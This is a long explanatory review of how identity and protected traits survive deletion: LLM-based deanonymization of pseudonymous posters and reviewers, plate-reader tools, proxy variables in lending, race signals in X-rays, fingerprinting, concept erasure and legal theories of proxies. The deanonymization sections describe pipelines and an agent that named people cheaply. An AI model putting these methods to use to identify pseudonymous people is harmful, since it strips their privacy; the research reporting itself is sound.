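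WIRED's reconstruction showed the prompts and search forms but not the model's underlying instructions or the checks on Flock's servers. It is good evidence of what Flock designed the tool to do, but it doesn't measure how often the tool names the right person. Flock's spokesperson, Paris Lewbel, did not dispute the features, but said the tool was still in development with a small group of police partners, might change before release, and was separate from the licence-plate product. The two products are separate, but that matters little to a driver when one reads their plate and the other connects it to a name.

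Accurate results can also cause harm. At least 50 law-enforcement officials have been accused of or charged with misusing plate readers, and 46 of the cases involved Flock cameras, according to a Washington Post count cited by The Next Web. Some allegedly stalked former partners, and a more accurate system would have been worse for those victims. On 13 August 2026, Flock announced new safeguards, including a default retention period of seven days, which would halve the 14-day witness search if police forces keep it. OS Investigate asks for a reason before a search but, as Gizmodo reported, doesn't appear to require any particular detail.

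### Text: linking what people write

Researchers have directly measured how well pseudonymous writing can replace a face for identifying people, in tests on tens of thousands of users. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues used large language models to match accounts that belong to the same person. The models first extract features from a user's posts, such as their city, profession and hobbies. A search then finds the most similar profiles among the candidates, and a stronger model examines the most likely ones and either chooses a match or abstains. The method ranks its matches by confidence, so an attacker can keep only those most likely to be correct.

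Almost all of the features are ordinary attributes that narrow an anonymity set. For comparison, Lermen and colleagues used an older method developed to identify Netflix users from their film ratings, which also looks for rare combinations. That method needs structured data, such as a list of films with scores, but language models can produce something similar from ordinary conversation.

The team built three datasets in which it knew the correct matches. The first links LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, using people who had posted their LinkedIn address there. The team removed the names and links before testing. The second splits the activity of 9,781 Reddit users between a general film forum and smaller ones. The third splits Reddit users' comments into earlier and later halves, with a one-year gap between them.

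The researchers measured the share of people with a true match whom each method identified correctly (recall) when a fixed share of its guesses had to be right (precision). The best results reached 68% recall at 90% precision, while the older method's recall was close to zero. On the LinkedIn data, with about 89,000 candidates, the full method reached 45.1% recall at 99% precision, compared with 0.1% for the older method.

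The LinkedIn test also shows how success falls as the pool grows. The last two rows extend the trend beyond the data.

| Candidates | Recall at 90% precision, full method | Recall at 90% precision, similarity search only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 45.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 27.4% | 0% |

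The full method loses about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in the pool. The scaling law of Rocher and colleagues predicted a much faster decline for text, but it was based on a different technique. Lermen and colleagues rely mainly on what people write about, which gives much more to match than style does. Such a forecast evidently holds only for the technique it is based on.

In the film test, recall at 90% precision was 8.5% overall, but it ranged from 3.1% for people who had discussed one film in both places to 48.1% for those who had discussed ten or more.

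The researchers also gave an AI agent web access and a description of a person, without a fixed list of candidates. It correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users at 90% precision, for between $1 and $4 each. These were again people who had linked their real identities. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists who had been promised some privacy, which Anthropic had published after partly redacting them. The agent ran on the 33 transcripts that discussed past research and named 11 people. The researchers judged nine of the names correct, but they could not fully verify them, and the sample is small.

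Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their data probably overstates recall, because people who link their accounts publicly may not care much about anonymity. Two halves of one Reddit account also resemble each other more than a person's official and secret accounts would. The researchers argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to the real world, so they emphasise high precision.

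That argument is weaker than it looks, because precision also depends on the number of correct identifications. If the method correctly identifies 550 of 1,000 people and wrongly identifies 61, its precision is 90%. If it correctly identifies only half as many ordinary pseudonymous users, 275, and still wrongly identifies 61, its precision falls to 82%.

Their main tests also assume that every person has a match among the candidates. In practice a forum user may not be on LinkedIn at all. If $\pi$ is the share of people who do have a match, then

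$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot TPR}{\pi \cdot TPR + \pi \cdot FMR + (1-\pi) \cdot FPIR}$$

where $TPR$ is the recall, $FMR$ is the share of people with a match for whom the method picks the wrong one, and $FPIR$ is the share of people without a match for whom it picks anyone. Suppose these rates are 55%, 5% and 1%. Precision is 92% when everyone has a match, 80% when one person in ten does, and only 5% when one in a thousand does. An attacker can restore it by accepting only the most confident matches, which means finding fewer people. In the Reddit test with the one-year gap, a simpler version of the method still found about 9% of people at 90% precision when only one in 10,000 had a match.

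The same formula applies to cameras. When police search for a suspect who may not be in the footage, $\pi$ is low, and benchmark scores are little help in predicting how well the search will work.

Population size matters for shorter texts too. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tested whether an AI company could recognise users whose chatbot prompts arrive through a service that hides their identity. The company could re-identify 50 to 75% of about 30 users in at least one conversation, but at most 10% of users in groups of 500 to 1,500. The two results come from different datasets, so size may not explain the whole gap. Both allow the method to wrongly match up to 10% of people who aren't on its list, which would produce many false matches if most users were strangers. Users remained largely vulnerable even when their prompts were rewritten.

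### Anonymous reviews

*De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tests re-identification on 147,367 anonymous peer reviews from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Given one review, the method looks for others by the same person. A similarity search keeps 2,000 candidates, and a language model then compares them in groups of ten, keeping two from each group, until no more than twenty remain. The method repeats this five times with different groups and combines the scores.

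Nobody outside the conference knows who wrote the reviews, so nine volunteers checked the results for reviews they had written themselves. The top five results included another review by the same person in 7 of 25 test cases (28%), and the top twenty did in 11 (44%). Random guessing would succeed in 0.03% and 0.13% of cases, respectively. With so few test cases, the true rate for the top twenty could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 63%. The method also only links anonymous reviews to each other, so an attacker would still need to work out which of the twenty results is right and then find a name.

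It did better on 1,500 bloggers with ten posts each, where the top twenty results included another post by the same author 94% of the time. A blog post probably reveals more about its author than a review does, and there were nine other posts by the same author to find.

Results from a short list of candidates can look more alarming than they are. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave a language model the title and abstract of a paper and five possible authors who work on similar subjects. The model ranked the true author first 42% of the time, compared with 11% for twenty graduate researchers. A random guess would be right 20% of the time, so the model did nearly four times as well as the researchers but only about twice as well as chance.

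In a harder version, where the candidates' research overlapped more closely, the model narrowed five candidates to an average of 2.78, and the true author was among them 51% of the time. Picking that many names at random would have included the true author about 56% of the time. When the other four candidates came from unrelated fields, the model kept the true author 84% of the time and narrowed the list to fewer than two names on average. It seems mostly to have matched topics to researchers, which doesn't help much when all the candidates work in the same field.

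### Which substitutes match face identification

When the picture is good and the population is large, face identification still works far better than methods that don't use the face. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face software on galleries of up to 12 million people, compared with 750 in Market-1501. With posed photographs, the best programs miss the right person in well under one search in a hundred. But street cameras seldom capture posed photographs. Accuracy falls when a face is turned, shaded or blurred, and face software can't identify someone seen from behind.

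Matching clothes and build is therefore a substitute for face recognition, and sometimes a better one, for following someone through a station, a shopping centre or a demonstration over a few hours. The evidence supports this for crowds of hundreds to a few thousand, with a person checking the results, but not for a whole city, where even a low rate of false matches produces long lists of strangers. Once people change their clothes, which may be the next morning, performance can drop by half even among 71 people. People who wear the same outfit all winter, as in Wessler's example, are the exception.

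Number plates come closer to face identification over long periods and large areas. A plate normally stays with a car for years, and its registration links it to a name much as a labelled photograph links a face to one. This works only if a camera sees the car, the police keep the records and the owner is driving, so it cannot identify people on foot.

Text-based methods can identify people across years and among tens of thousands of candidates, but only people who write enough. The best methods find around half of them with enough precision to be useful to an investigator, and it is uncertain how well they would work among millions of candidates. They cannot help a police officer who has only a picture of a stranger. But they matter more than camera-based methods to an AI developer that forbids its model to identify people, because each step is summarising, searching or comparing text, which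 the model routinely does for legitimate reasons.

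## Why deleting a forbidden variable leaves its information behind

A language model can often work out who wrote a set of anonymous posts because their topics and personal details carry much of the information that a name would. Deleting a column from a table of data, whether a law requires it or a developer chooses to, can leave information behind in the same way. A lender that removes race from its records still has postcodes, first names and spending habits, and a program can often predict race from them.

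*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), an early paper on discrimination by algorithms, uses the term "redundant encoding" for replacing a test for group membership with another test that is, in practice, essentially equivalent. The best-known example is redlining, in which lenders refuse to do business in mostly Black neighbourhoods. Redundant encoding can also lead to discrimination without anyone noticing. For example, information about someone's group may be spread so thinly through years of online activity that no single click reveals it.

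"Fairness through unawareness" is the policy of leaving a protected trait (one the law restricts using in decisions, such as race or sex) out of the data and treating the result as fair. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) calls the policy "ineffective" because of redundant encodings, which are ways to predict the trait from other features. According to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), the policy reduces explicit bias, but correlated features such as location can still let the trait influence the decision.

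### Why an accurate model rebuilds the variable

Write $A$ for the deleted variable, which is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. Write $X$ for the remaining features and $Y$ for the outcome that the model predicts. A model that aims only at accuracy will approach the average outcome among people with the same $X$, which is

$$E[Y \mid X] = E[Y \mid X, A=0] + P(A=1 \mid X)\,\Delta(X)$$

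Here $\Delta(X)$ is the difference in expected outcome between members and non-members whose other features are the same. The term $P(A=1 \mid X)$ is a prediction of the deleted variable. It is part of the most accurate prediction of the outcome, even if nobody asks for it or intends to evade a rule.

Suppose 20% of one group and 10% of another fail to repay their loans, and nothing else affects repayment. The first group makes up 90% of the people in the north of a town and 10% of those in the south. A model that uses only the district will predict a 19% risk in the north and 11% in the south. If the districts are the same size, its predictions average 18.2% for the first group and 11.8% for the second, a gap of 6.4 percentage points compared with the real gap of ten. It also assigns a 19% risk to northerners from the lower-risk group, whose real risk is 10%, so they would have been better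 off if the lender had known their group.

The deleted variable therefore still affects predictions if the remaining features are informative about it and it helps to predict the outcome. If each group made up half of each district, the district would give no information about group and the model would predict 15% for everyone. If both groups repaid equally often, $\Delta$ would be zero and inferring people's group would not improve the model's predictions. Even then, someone could train a program to predict people's group from their district. The model could also treat the groups differently on average because they differ in something else that matters for the prediction, such as income.

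For a ban on face identification, only the information in the permitted attributes matters. The operator is trying to learn the forbidden result itself, a person's identity, so any feature that helps to predict it is useful.

### How weak signals add up

None of the remaining features has to be a good predictor on its own. Suppose each of several signals correctly indicates someone's group 60% of the time, and a program takes a majority vote. If the signals' errors are independent, the vote quickly becomes reliable as signals are added. The last column of the table instead covers the case where some people are easier to classify than others, so whether one signal is right has a correlation of 0.1 with whether another is.

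| Number of signals | Vote is right, independent signals | Vote is right, correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 68% |
| 25 | 85% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 73% |

If each signal is right 60% of the time, a vote among enough independent signals can be right almost 100% of the time. With a correlation of 0.1 between signals, the limit is about 74%, however many signals the program has. If the signals are all copies of one another, the vote stays at 60%. The number of columns in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to how well they reveal a deleted variable, because many may measure the same thing.

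Dependence between features can also make them more revealing in combination. Suppose two features each take the values 0 and 1 equally often in both groups, but they always match in one group and always differ in the other. Neither feature alone gives any information about a person's group, but the two together identify it exactly. A reviewer who checked the features one at a time for links to race would approve both.

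### Race in X-rays

Neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, which radiologists have generally assumed nobody can do. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained such networks in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. The chest X-rays came from three collections covering about 209,000 patients. The researchers measured success by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random member of a group higher than a random person outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. On X-rays the models reached 0.91 to 0.99, including on images from hospitals that had not supplied the training data.

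The obvious explanations accounted for little of this. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and build together gave 0.65. One check was less clear-cut, because a model trained on data balanced for disease reached only 0.75, though balancing may also have left it with fewer images.

The researchers then degraded the images. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels and was still better than chance at 4 by 4. It was 0.74 to 0.80 with added noise and 0.64 to 0.72 with blurring. One filter removed so much that the radiologists on the team could not tell that the pictures were X-rays, but the models still predicted race well. In most cases the models did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that removing race from medical images might be impossible.

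Later researchers have looked for the source of this signal. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) kept only the number of pixels of each shade of grey, discarding all image structure, and still got an AUC of 0.77. Shades of grey depend on the machine and its settings as well as on the body. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) linked the signal to how staff take the X-ray, and *RadDiff* (2026) concluded that non-biological factors largely drive race prediction. But Gichoya's team had found that models trained on images from a single machine or hospital could also predict race, so differences in equipment are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

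Race is much harder to predict from heart ultrasound. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained models on videos from two health systems. A model trained on one system's videos predicted sex in the other's with an AUC of 0.85, but race with only 0.63 to 0.71. When the team changed the mix of patients in the training data so that race was correlated with sex or age, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85, depending on the mix. A model can evidently appear to predict race when it is detecting something else that differs between the groups in its data. This doesn't refute the X-ray findings, because heart ultrasound shows different things.

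Deleting the race column leaves the racial signal in the X-ray images, whether it comes from bones or from machine settings. The source matters more to someone trying to remove the signal from the images. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cropped X-rays to a box around the lungs before training models to diagnose disease. On images from another hospital, the AUC for predicting race from the models' internal representations fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while the diagnostic AUC barely changed. On images from the original hospital, cropping made no difference to race prediction.

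A model that could predict race doesn't necessarily use it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, using 230,697 images from one Boston hospital. Simple classifiers recovered race from six models' representations with an average AUC of 0.83. When the researchers subtracted from the representations everything that a linear formula could predict from race, the models' accuracy at detecting medical findings fell by only 0.0015. Removing heart failure, which was harder to recover than race, lowered accuracy by twelve times as much. In the formula above, race was easy to predict from $X$, but $\Delta$ was close to zero.

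Accuracy still differed between racial groups by an average of 0.069, and removing race would not have closed that gap. But Kim and colleagues measured only linear use of race, and a nonlinear network could still recover it from the altered data with an AUC of 0.91. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, by contrast, links the encoding of traits to unequal performance. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, wrote that it was unclear how to establish whether a model uses what it encodes. A later section covers formal tests for this, which exist for some kinds of program.

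### Criminal records on job forms

Information can survive deletion, as X-rays show, and markets offer evidence of how people use what remains. Many US states and cities have "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. The laws aim to help people with records, who are disproportionately Black men, get past the first stage of hiring.

Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after "ban the box" laws barred questions about criminal records on job applications. They assigned race and criminal history at random. Before the ban, employers that asked about records called white applicants slightly more often than identical Black applicants. After it, that gap became more than four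 times larger, according to the University of Michigan's *Starr and Agan find that 'ban the box' laws may increase employment discrimination*. Employers who couldn't see records probably guessed at them from race, using a protected trait as a substitute for the deleted variable. This hurt Black applicants without records, who could no longer show that they had none.

Because of random assignment, differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain the wider gap. The main doubt is whether the wider gap led to fewer jobs, because a callback is only an early step in hiring and the applicants were all young men in two places.

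Doleac and Hansen, in *Does “Ban the Box” Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers*, compared employment in places that adopted the laws at different times. They found that the laws reduced the probability of having a job by 3.4 percentage points for young, low-skilled Black men and 2.3 points for young, low-skilled Hispanic men. Deborah Kreuze, summarising their work, noted that employment rose among older, low-skilled Black men and highly educated Black women. That pattern would make sense if employers were avoiding the groups they thought most likely to have a recent record.

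These estimates are less secure. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, a US Census Bureau working paper, corrected errors in how Doleac and Hansen had coded the laws. Their result stayed much the same in the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly employment survey, but the paper found no detectable effect in the larger American Community Survey. The difference between the two surveys' results was statistically significant. According to the Washington Examiner's *Study: 'Ban the Box' Can Increase Racial Discrimination*, the economists Daniel Shoag and Stan Veuger concluded that the laws help low-skilled African American workers and probably harm women. There is good evidence that employers turned to race when choosing whom to call, but economists have not settled whether fewer Black men ended up in work.

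### Sex in insurance prices

Insurers in the European Union used to charge men and women different prices when statistics supported it. In the Test-Achats case of March 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exemption that allowed this, effective 21 December 2012.

Before the change, Germany's insurance industry association commissioned forecasts from Oxera, a consultancy. Life Insurance International reported that Oxera expected women aged 40 to pay about 30% more for term life insurance, and women aged 20 to pay at least 11% more for car insurance. Such forecasts describe what would happen if prices for men and women moved to a point between the two. Some real evidence was available from the Netherlands and Belgium, which had already banned the use of sex in pricing car insurance, and Oxera's *Gender in insurance market* included both countries in its estimates.

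British car insurance quotes didn't follow the forecast. The comparison website GoCompare looked at 7 million quotes from the year around the change and found that they fell by £146 overall and rose only for women aged 17 to 20, by £9 (reported in Newcastle University, 2016). That £9 would be the forecast 11% rise only if those women had been paying about £82 a year, far less than young drivers pay.

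Redundant encoding is one possible explanation. Insurers still knew people's occupation, car and mileage, all of which differ between men and women on average. On the day the ruling took effect, the Automobile Association told drivers in a press release, *Gender Neutral Insurance* (2012), that pricing by occupation or age could still give women lower premiums in some cases.

The evidence for that explanation is thin, however. GoCompare's figures don't include a comparison with a country where the ruling left car insurance unchanged, such as the Netherlands or Belgium. Quotes also fell for men and women together, which suggests that something besides the ruling was moving prices. The German press reported the opposite. Schanze's *Injustice by Generalization* quotes a January 2013 newspaper headline that translates as "More expensive for all". A better test would compare how much weight insurers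 gave to occupation before and after the ruling, for drivers with otherwise identical records. Occupation may also predict accidents for reasons unrelated to sex, such as the hours people drive, so a heavier weight would not by itself prove that insurers were using it as a proxy for sex.

### Cookies and device identifiers

For years, advertisers tracked people across websites with third-party cookies, small files that a company other than the website's owner stores in the browser. Apps used an advertising identifier, a number that the phone supplies to every app. Safari and Firefox now block tracking cookies by default, and since 2021 Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before reading the identifier.

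A tracker without either can use fingerprinting. It reads the browser version, screen size, time zone, installed fonts and the exact way the device draws an image, and combines them into a code. Each detail is ordinary, and websites have legitimate uses for many of them, such as fitting a page to the screen. In 2010 Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found that more than 80% of about 470,000 browsers were unique. His volunteers had come to a site about tracking and were probably more technical than most people. French researchers later found that only about a third of roughly two million browsers on an ordinary popular website were unique.

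Konrad Kollnig and colleagues at Oxford compared 1,759 iPhone apps from before and after Apple's change. They found a few apps that sent device details to a server and got back a shared identifier, which Apple's rules forbid. Google had prohibited companies that use its advertising products from fingerprinting, but it relaxed that policy in February 2025. Britain's privacy regulator called the decision irresponsible.

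It is difficult to show that the limits caused any of this, because Eckersley's experiment preceded them by years. A handful of apps out of 1,759 is also a small number, although code that runs on a company's own servers is hard for outsiders to detect. Fingerprints change when people update their software, so they are less durable than the identifier they replace.

### Removing the information itself

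Deleting a column removes only one copy of the information. Concept erasure aims to remove the information from the remaining data as well. It usually works on embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent a text or an image.

The best-known method is *LEACE* (2023). Its guarantee covers linear classifiers, which multiply each number in the embedding by a weight and add up the results. The paper proves that no linear classifier can predict a trait better than a constant guess exactly when the average embedding is the same for every group. LEACE achieves this with the smallest possible change to the data:

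$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - E[X])$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction. $P$ then picks out the directions that correlate with the trait, $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from $x$.

In one test, the researchers removed gender from embeddings of short biographies and predicted each person's profession. Linear classifiers could no longer recover gender, and accuracy on professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. A measure of the gap in how well the system recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the profession classifier on the altered embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158, even though linear classifiers still could not recover gender from those embeddings.

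Groups with equal averages can still be distinguishable. If a number is 0 for everyone in one group, and −1 for half of the other group and +1 for the rest, both averages are 0 and no linear classifier can separate the groups. A program that ignores the minus sign separates them perfectly. This is how the nonlinear network recovered race after Kim and colleagues had removed the linear traces of race. Linear models can also reveal the trait when combined. According to *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022), a classifier with two outputs cannot leak the erased trait, under certain assumptions, but one with many outputs can sometimes reveal it completely.

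Erasure also conflicts with useful work when the trait and the task go together. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give the example of a hospital that shares embeddings of X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, a common treatment for it. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average embeddings of patients with and without a collapsed lung. Suppose erasure has worked within each diagnosis, so that patients with and without tubes have the same average there. Across all patients, the averages for people with and without tubes then differ by

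$$\beta\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

where $\beta$ is the share of patients with tubes who have a collapsed lung, minus the share among patients without tubes. If $\beta$ isn't zero, this difference can disappear only when $m_1 = m_0$, and then a linear classifier can no longer detect the collapsed lung. The hospital must therefore give up the diagnosis, accept that the embeddings reveal tubes across the whole population, or accept that they reveal tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

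The diagnosis itself also carries information about the tube. If 70% of patients with tubes and 10% of those without have a collapsed lung, $\beta$ is 0.6, and the diagnosis alone predicts a tube with an AUC of 0.8. A proposal by He and colleagues is to erase the difference only within each diagnosis and accept what the diagnosis reveals. On hospital X-rays, this recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE.

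Stronger methods also target nonlinear classifiers. Complete erasure requires the whole distribution of the altered data, not just its average, to be the same for every group. *MUtE* (2026) points out that a function that returns the same constant for everyone meets this requirement, so erasure is worthwhile only if something useful survives. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) removes nonlinear traces gradually and tracks how much useful information is lost. It reports smaller losses for more capable models, whose representations keep different attributes further apart. In the experiments in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), the erased concept stayed hidden even as it overlapped more with the information to be kept, but more of that information was lost. However, no experiment can test every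 possible classifier, and the *LEACE* paper conjectures that blocking all of them without ruining the data is intractable unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose.

Methods for erasing a trait from data need examples in which the trait is known. A developer who wants to erase race must first know the race of at least a sample of people. An input ban, which prohibits using a stated kind of data, can therefore stop a developer from finding and removing traces of that data elsewhere.

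Erasure could do little to enforce a ban on identifying people in video. A tracking program needs to know which images show the same person, and the information that distinguishes people is also what identifies them. Erasing all of it would leave the program unable to track anyone. The developer could erase something narrower, such as whatever the embedding reveals about the face, but the program could then still link images of the same person by their coat.

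## What makes a permitted feature a proxy

A developer who removes faces from a tracking program's data but leaves coats still has to decide whether matching coats amounts to matching faces. Legal scholars and philosophers have argued over a similar question about race and sex. They call a feature that stands in for another a proxy, but disagree about what makes it one. In a draft paper, *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025), Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, sorts out the dispute by first separating two problems.

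Banning one proxy leads an AI system to use another. A lender that may not use race can turn to ZIP codes, and if the law forbids those too, its system will find other features that predict repayment, perhaps slightly less well. The law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020) likewise warned in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that withholding the most intuitive proxies from an AI only makes it find less intuitive ones.

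The other, conceptual problem is what makes one feature a proxy for another at all. Johnson (2025), a philosopher, calls this the "hard proxy problem" in an article of that name. A programmer can't begin to remove race and all its proxies without a definition of a proxy, and *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, describes that definition as far from obvious. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) gives the example of a lending algorithm that turns people down for having attended a particular high school. The school may correlate closely with race, but many other features also correlate with race to some degree, and a lender that removed them all would have little left to predict with.

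Hellman writes $S$ for the protected trait, $P$ for the feature that may be a proxy and $T$ for what the decision-maker wants to predict, such as repayment. She groups the existing answers to what makes $P$ a proxy for $S$ into three families.

### Statistical, historical and intentional accounts

On the statistical account, whether $P$ is a proxy depends on why it predicts $T$. In Prince and Schwarcz's version, as Hellman describes it, $P$ is a proxy for $S$ when it predicts $T$ only because it correlates with $S$. The test is to add $S$ to the model and check whether $P$ still improves the prediction of $T$.

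Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose AI charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic testing for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership is a proxy for genetic information because it would probably not predict claims among people with the same genetic risk. Although most members are Black and the higher prices fall mainly on Black customers, membership is probably not a proxy for race, because it would still predict claims among people of the same race.

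Their own definition is weaker than Hellman's paraphrase, however. It requires that the usefulness of $P$ derive "at least in part" from its disproportionate effect on the protected group. The difference shows up in the invented town from the previous section, where one group has a 20% risk of not repaying and the other 10%, and the first group makes up 90% of the north and 10% of the south. Suppose incomes are also lower in the north, which adds five points to the risk of anyone who lives there. The average risk is then 24% in the north and 11% in the south, and the gap splits into two parts:

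$$\text{gap} = b + c\,\delta = 5 + 10 \times 0.8 = 13 \text{ points}$$

Here $b$ is the effect of the district among people of the same group, $c$ is the difference between the groups, and $\delta$ is the difference between the districts in the first group's share of residents. The district is a proxy under the "at least in part" version, because eight of the thirteen points come from group membership, but not under the "only" version, because $b$ isn't zero.

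The weaker version is closer to most people's idea of a proxy, but it needs a cut-off, because few features have a $\delta$ of exactly zero and even one with a $\delta$ of 0.01 would qualify. Prince and Schwarcz limit it differently, by asking whether the data available to the model could capture the protected trait's predictive power more directly. If race predicts repayment only through income, and the lender has good data on income, $c$ shrinks towards zero and the district stops being a proxy for race. The same feature can therefore be a proxy in one lender's model but not in another's.

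On Johnson's historical account, as Hellman summarizes it, $P$ is a proxy for $S$ when a chain of causes that began with discrimination against people with $S$ explains whom the decision-maker picks out by using $P$. $P$ and $S$ need not be correlated now, and Johnson calls the focus on correlation a "red herring". Suppose a bank still uses a lending boundary that officials drew decades ago to keep out Black borrowers, and the racial makeup is now the same on both sides. A statistical test would find no correlation between the boundary and race, but on Johnson's account the boundary could still be a proxy for race, because discrimination determined where officials drew it.

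Johnson's subtitle, *Proxies aren't intentional; they're intentional*, means that proxies needn't be deliberate but are "intentional" in the philosophers' sense of being about something. In a 2021 talk with almost the same title, summarised by York University's news site YFile, she rejected theories that depend on what the people involved had in mind and theories that reduce a proxy to a correlation. She drew on anti-individualism, the view that what a thought or symbol is about depends partly on its surroundings and history. For example, two people with identical brains could mean different substances by "water" if they had learned the word beside lakes of different liquids. Similarly, two algorithms could use the same column of ZIP codes, but only the one in a society with a history of housing discrimination would be making decisions about race.

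On the simplest account, the intentional one, $P$ is a proxy for $S$ only if somebody chose $P$ to pick out people with $S$. The US Supreme Court took this view in a 1979 case about hiring preferences for veterans. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, points out that a decision-maker can intend to harm a group and fail, or harm it by accident. He also observes that writers commonly distinguish intentional from unintentional proxy discrimination, which suggests that they think intent makes it worse but is not part of the definition.

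### Three cases that divide them

Hellman tests these accounts on hypothetical cases. In Facebook Group, which simplifies Prince and Schwarcz's example, the law forbids life insurers to use genetic information, and an insurer's algorithm uses membership of a support group for people with a genetic disease. (The actual US federal law on genetic discrimination covers health insurers and employers, and states differ on life insurance.) In Unintentional Redlining, a bank's algorithm has no data on race but uses ZIP codes to predict repayment, and so disproportionately excludes Black and Latino borrowers. In Diversity by Facially Neutral Means, a college that may not consider race gives preference to applicants whose parents didn't graduate from college, to admit more Black and Latino students.

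| Case | Statistical, "only" | Statistical, "at least in part" | Historical | Intentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Group | Proxy | Proxy | Probably not | Not a proxy |
| Unintentional Redlining | Not a proxy | Probably a proxy | Proxy | Not a proxy |
| Diversity by Facially Neutral Means | Proxy, if race is the only aim | Proxy | Probably a proxy | Proxy |

Facebook Group is a counterexample to the historical account. People with a genetic disease would form support groups even in a society that had never mistreated them, so past injustice doesn't explain the link between the group and the disease. The case is also a counterexample to the intentional account, because nobody told the algorithm to look for genetic risk. Under the intentional account, almost nothing in machine learning would count as a proxy, which is hard to accept when the insurer's prices follow the forbidden information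 so closely.

The Unintentional Redlining case is a counterexample to the strict statistical account, because ZIP codes reflect wealth and income, which predict repayment among people of the same race. Prince and Schwarcz's actual definition is weaker, and the case does not refute it if race adds anything to the prediction. Hellman's objection therefore works better against her paraphrase of their definition than against the definition itself.

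The college case raises the opposite difficulty. Each account can classify the preference as a proxy for race, but many people think the law should not treat what the college does like racial selection, while others disagree. In July 2025 the US attorney general, Pam Bondi, issued guidance that neutral criteria break federal law if an institution adopts them as proxies in order to advantage or disadvantage people by protected characteristics. The disagreement does not depend on further facts about how parents' education correlates with race.

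### Treating one feature as another

Hellman concludes that people use "proxy" in two ways. Used descriptively, it means that $P$ and $S$ are linked in some way. All three accounts describe links that people call proxy relationships, and she sees no way to choose one as correct. Used normatively, it means that $P$ should be treated as if it were $S$. She argues that people usually want to know whether $P$ should be treated this way, and that this is what they are judging when they react to her cases.

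Calling a feature a proxy in the normative sense doesn't settle whether using it is wrong. In US law, a decision based on race needs a very strong justification, while a decision on neutral grounds that happens to burden one race more than another needs a much weaker one. A decision based on a normative proxy for race falls into the stricter class, but it may still be permissible.

What should count as a proxy also varies with the subject. If Sarah can't attend her club's meeting, she can sign a form that makes Paul her proxy, whether or not their opinions correlate. If the rules instead let the club's president pick who votes in Sarah's place, that person would formally be her proxy, but their vote shouldn't count as hers, because voting is supposed to express the voter's own choice. Similarly, a theory of proxies in discrimination has to say what discrimination is and why the law protects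 some traits and not others.

People disagree about both. Hellman imagines Jack, who sincerely rejects race as a reason for hiring but unconsciously rates a Black candidate, Jamal, as less qualified. Jack has not discriminated by race if discrimination means acting on a reason he recognises as his own, but he has if it means that race caused the worse treatment. On the first view, an algorithm uses proxies only if a human tells it to, because it has no reasons of its own. On the second, any of the three kinds of link could still make a feature a proxy.

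Hellman takes the second view, that the law protects race and sex because treating people differently on those grounds is likely to demean them. Her test is therefore whether using $P$ expresses much the same thing as using $S$. A hiring program that marks down graduates of Wellesley meets this test because people know it is a women's college. Using parental education does not meet it. ZIP codes in lending are a closer case, but she thinks they plausibly meet it because the history of redlining is well known. Unlike Johnson, she gives weight to what people now associate with that history, not to the history itself.

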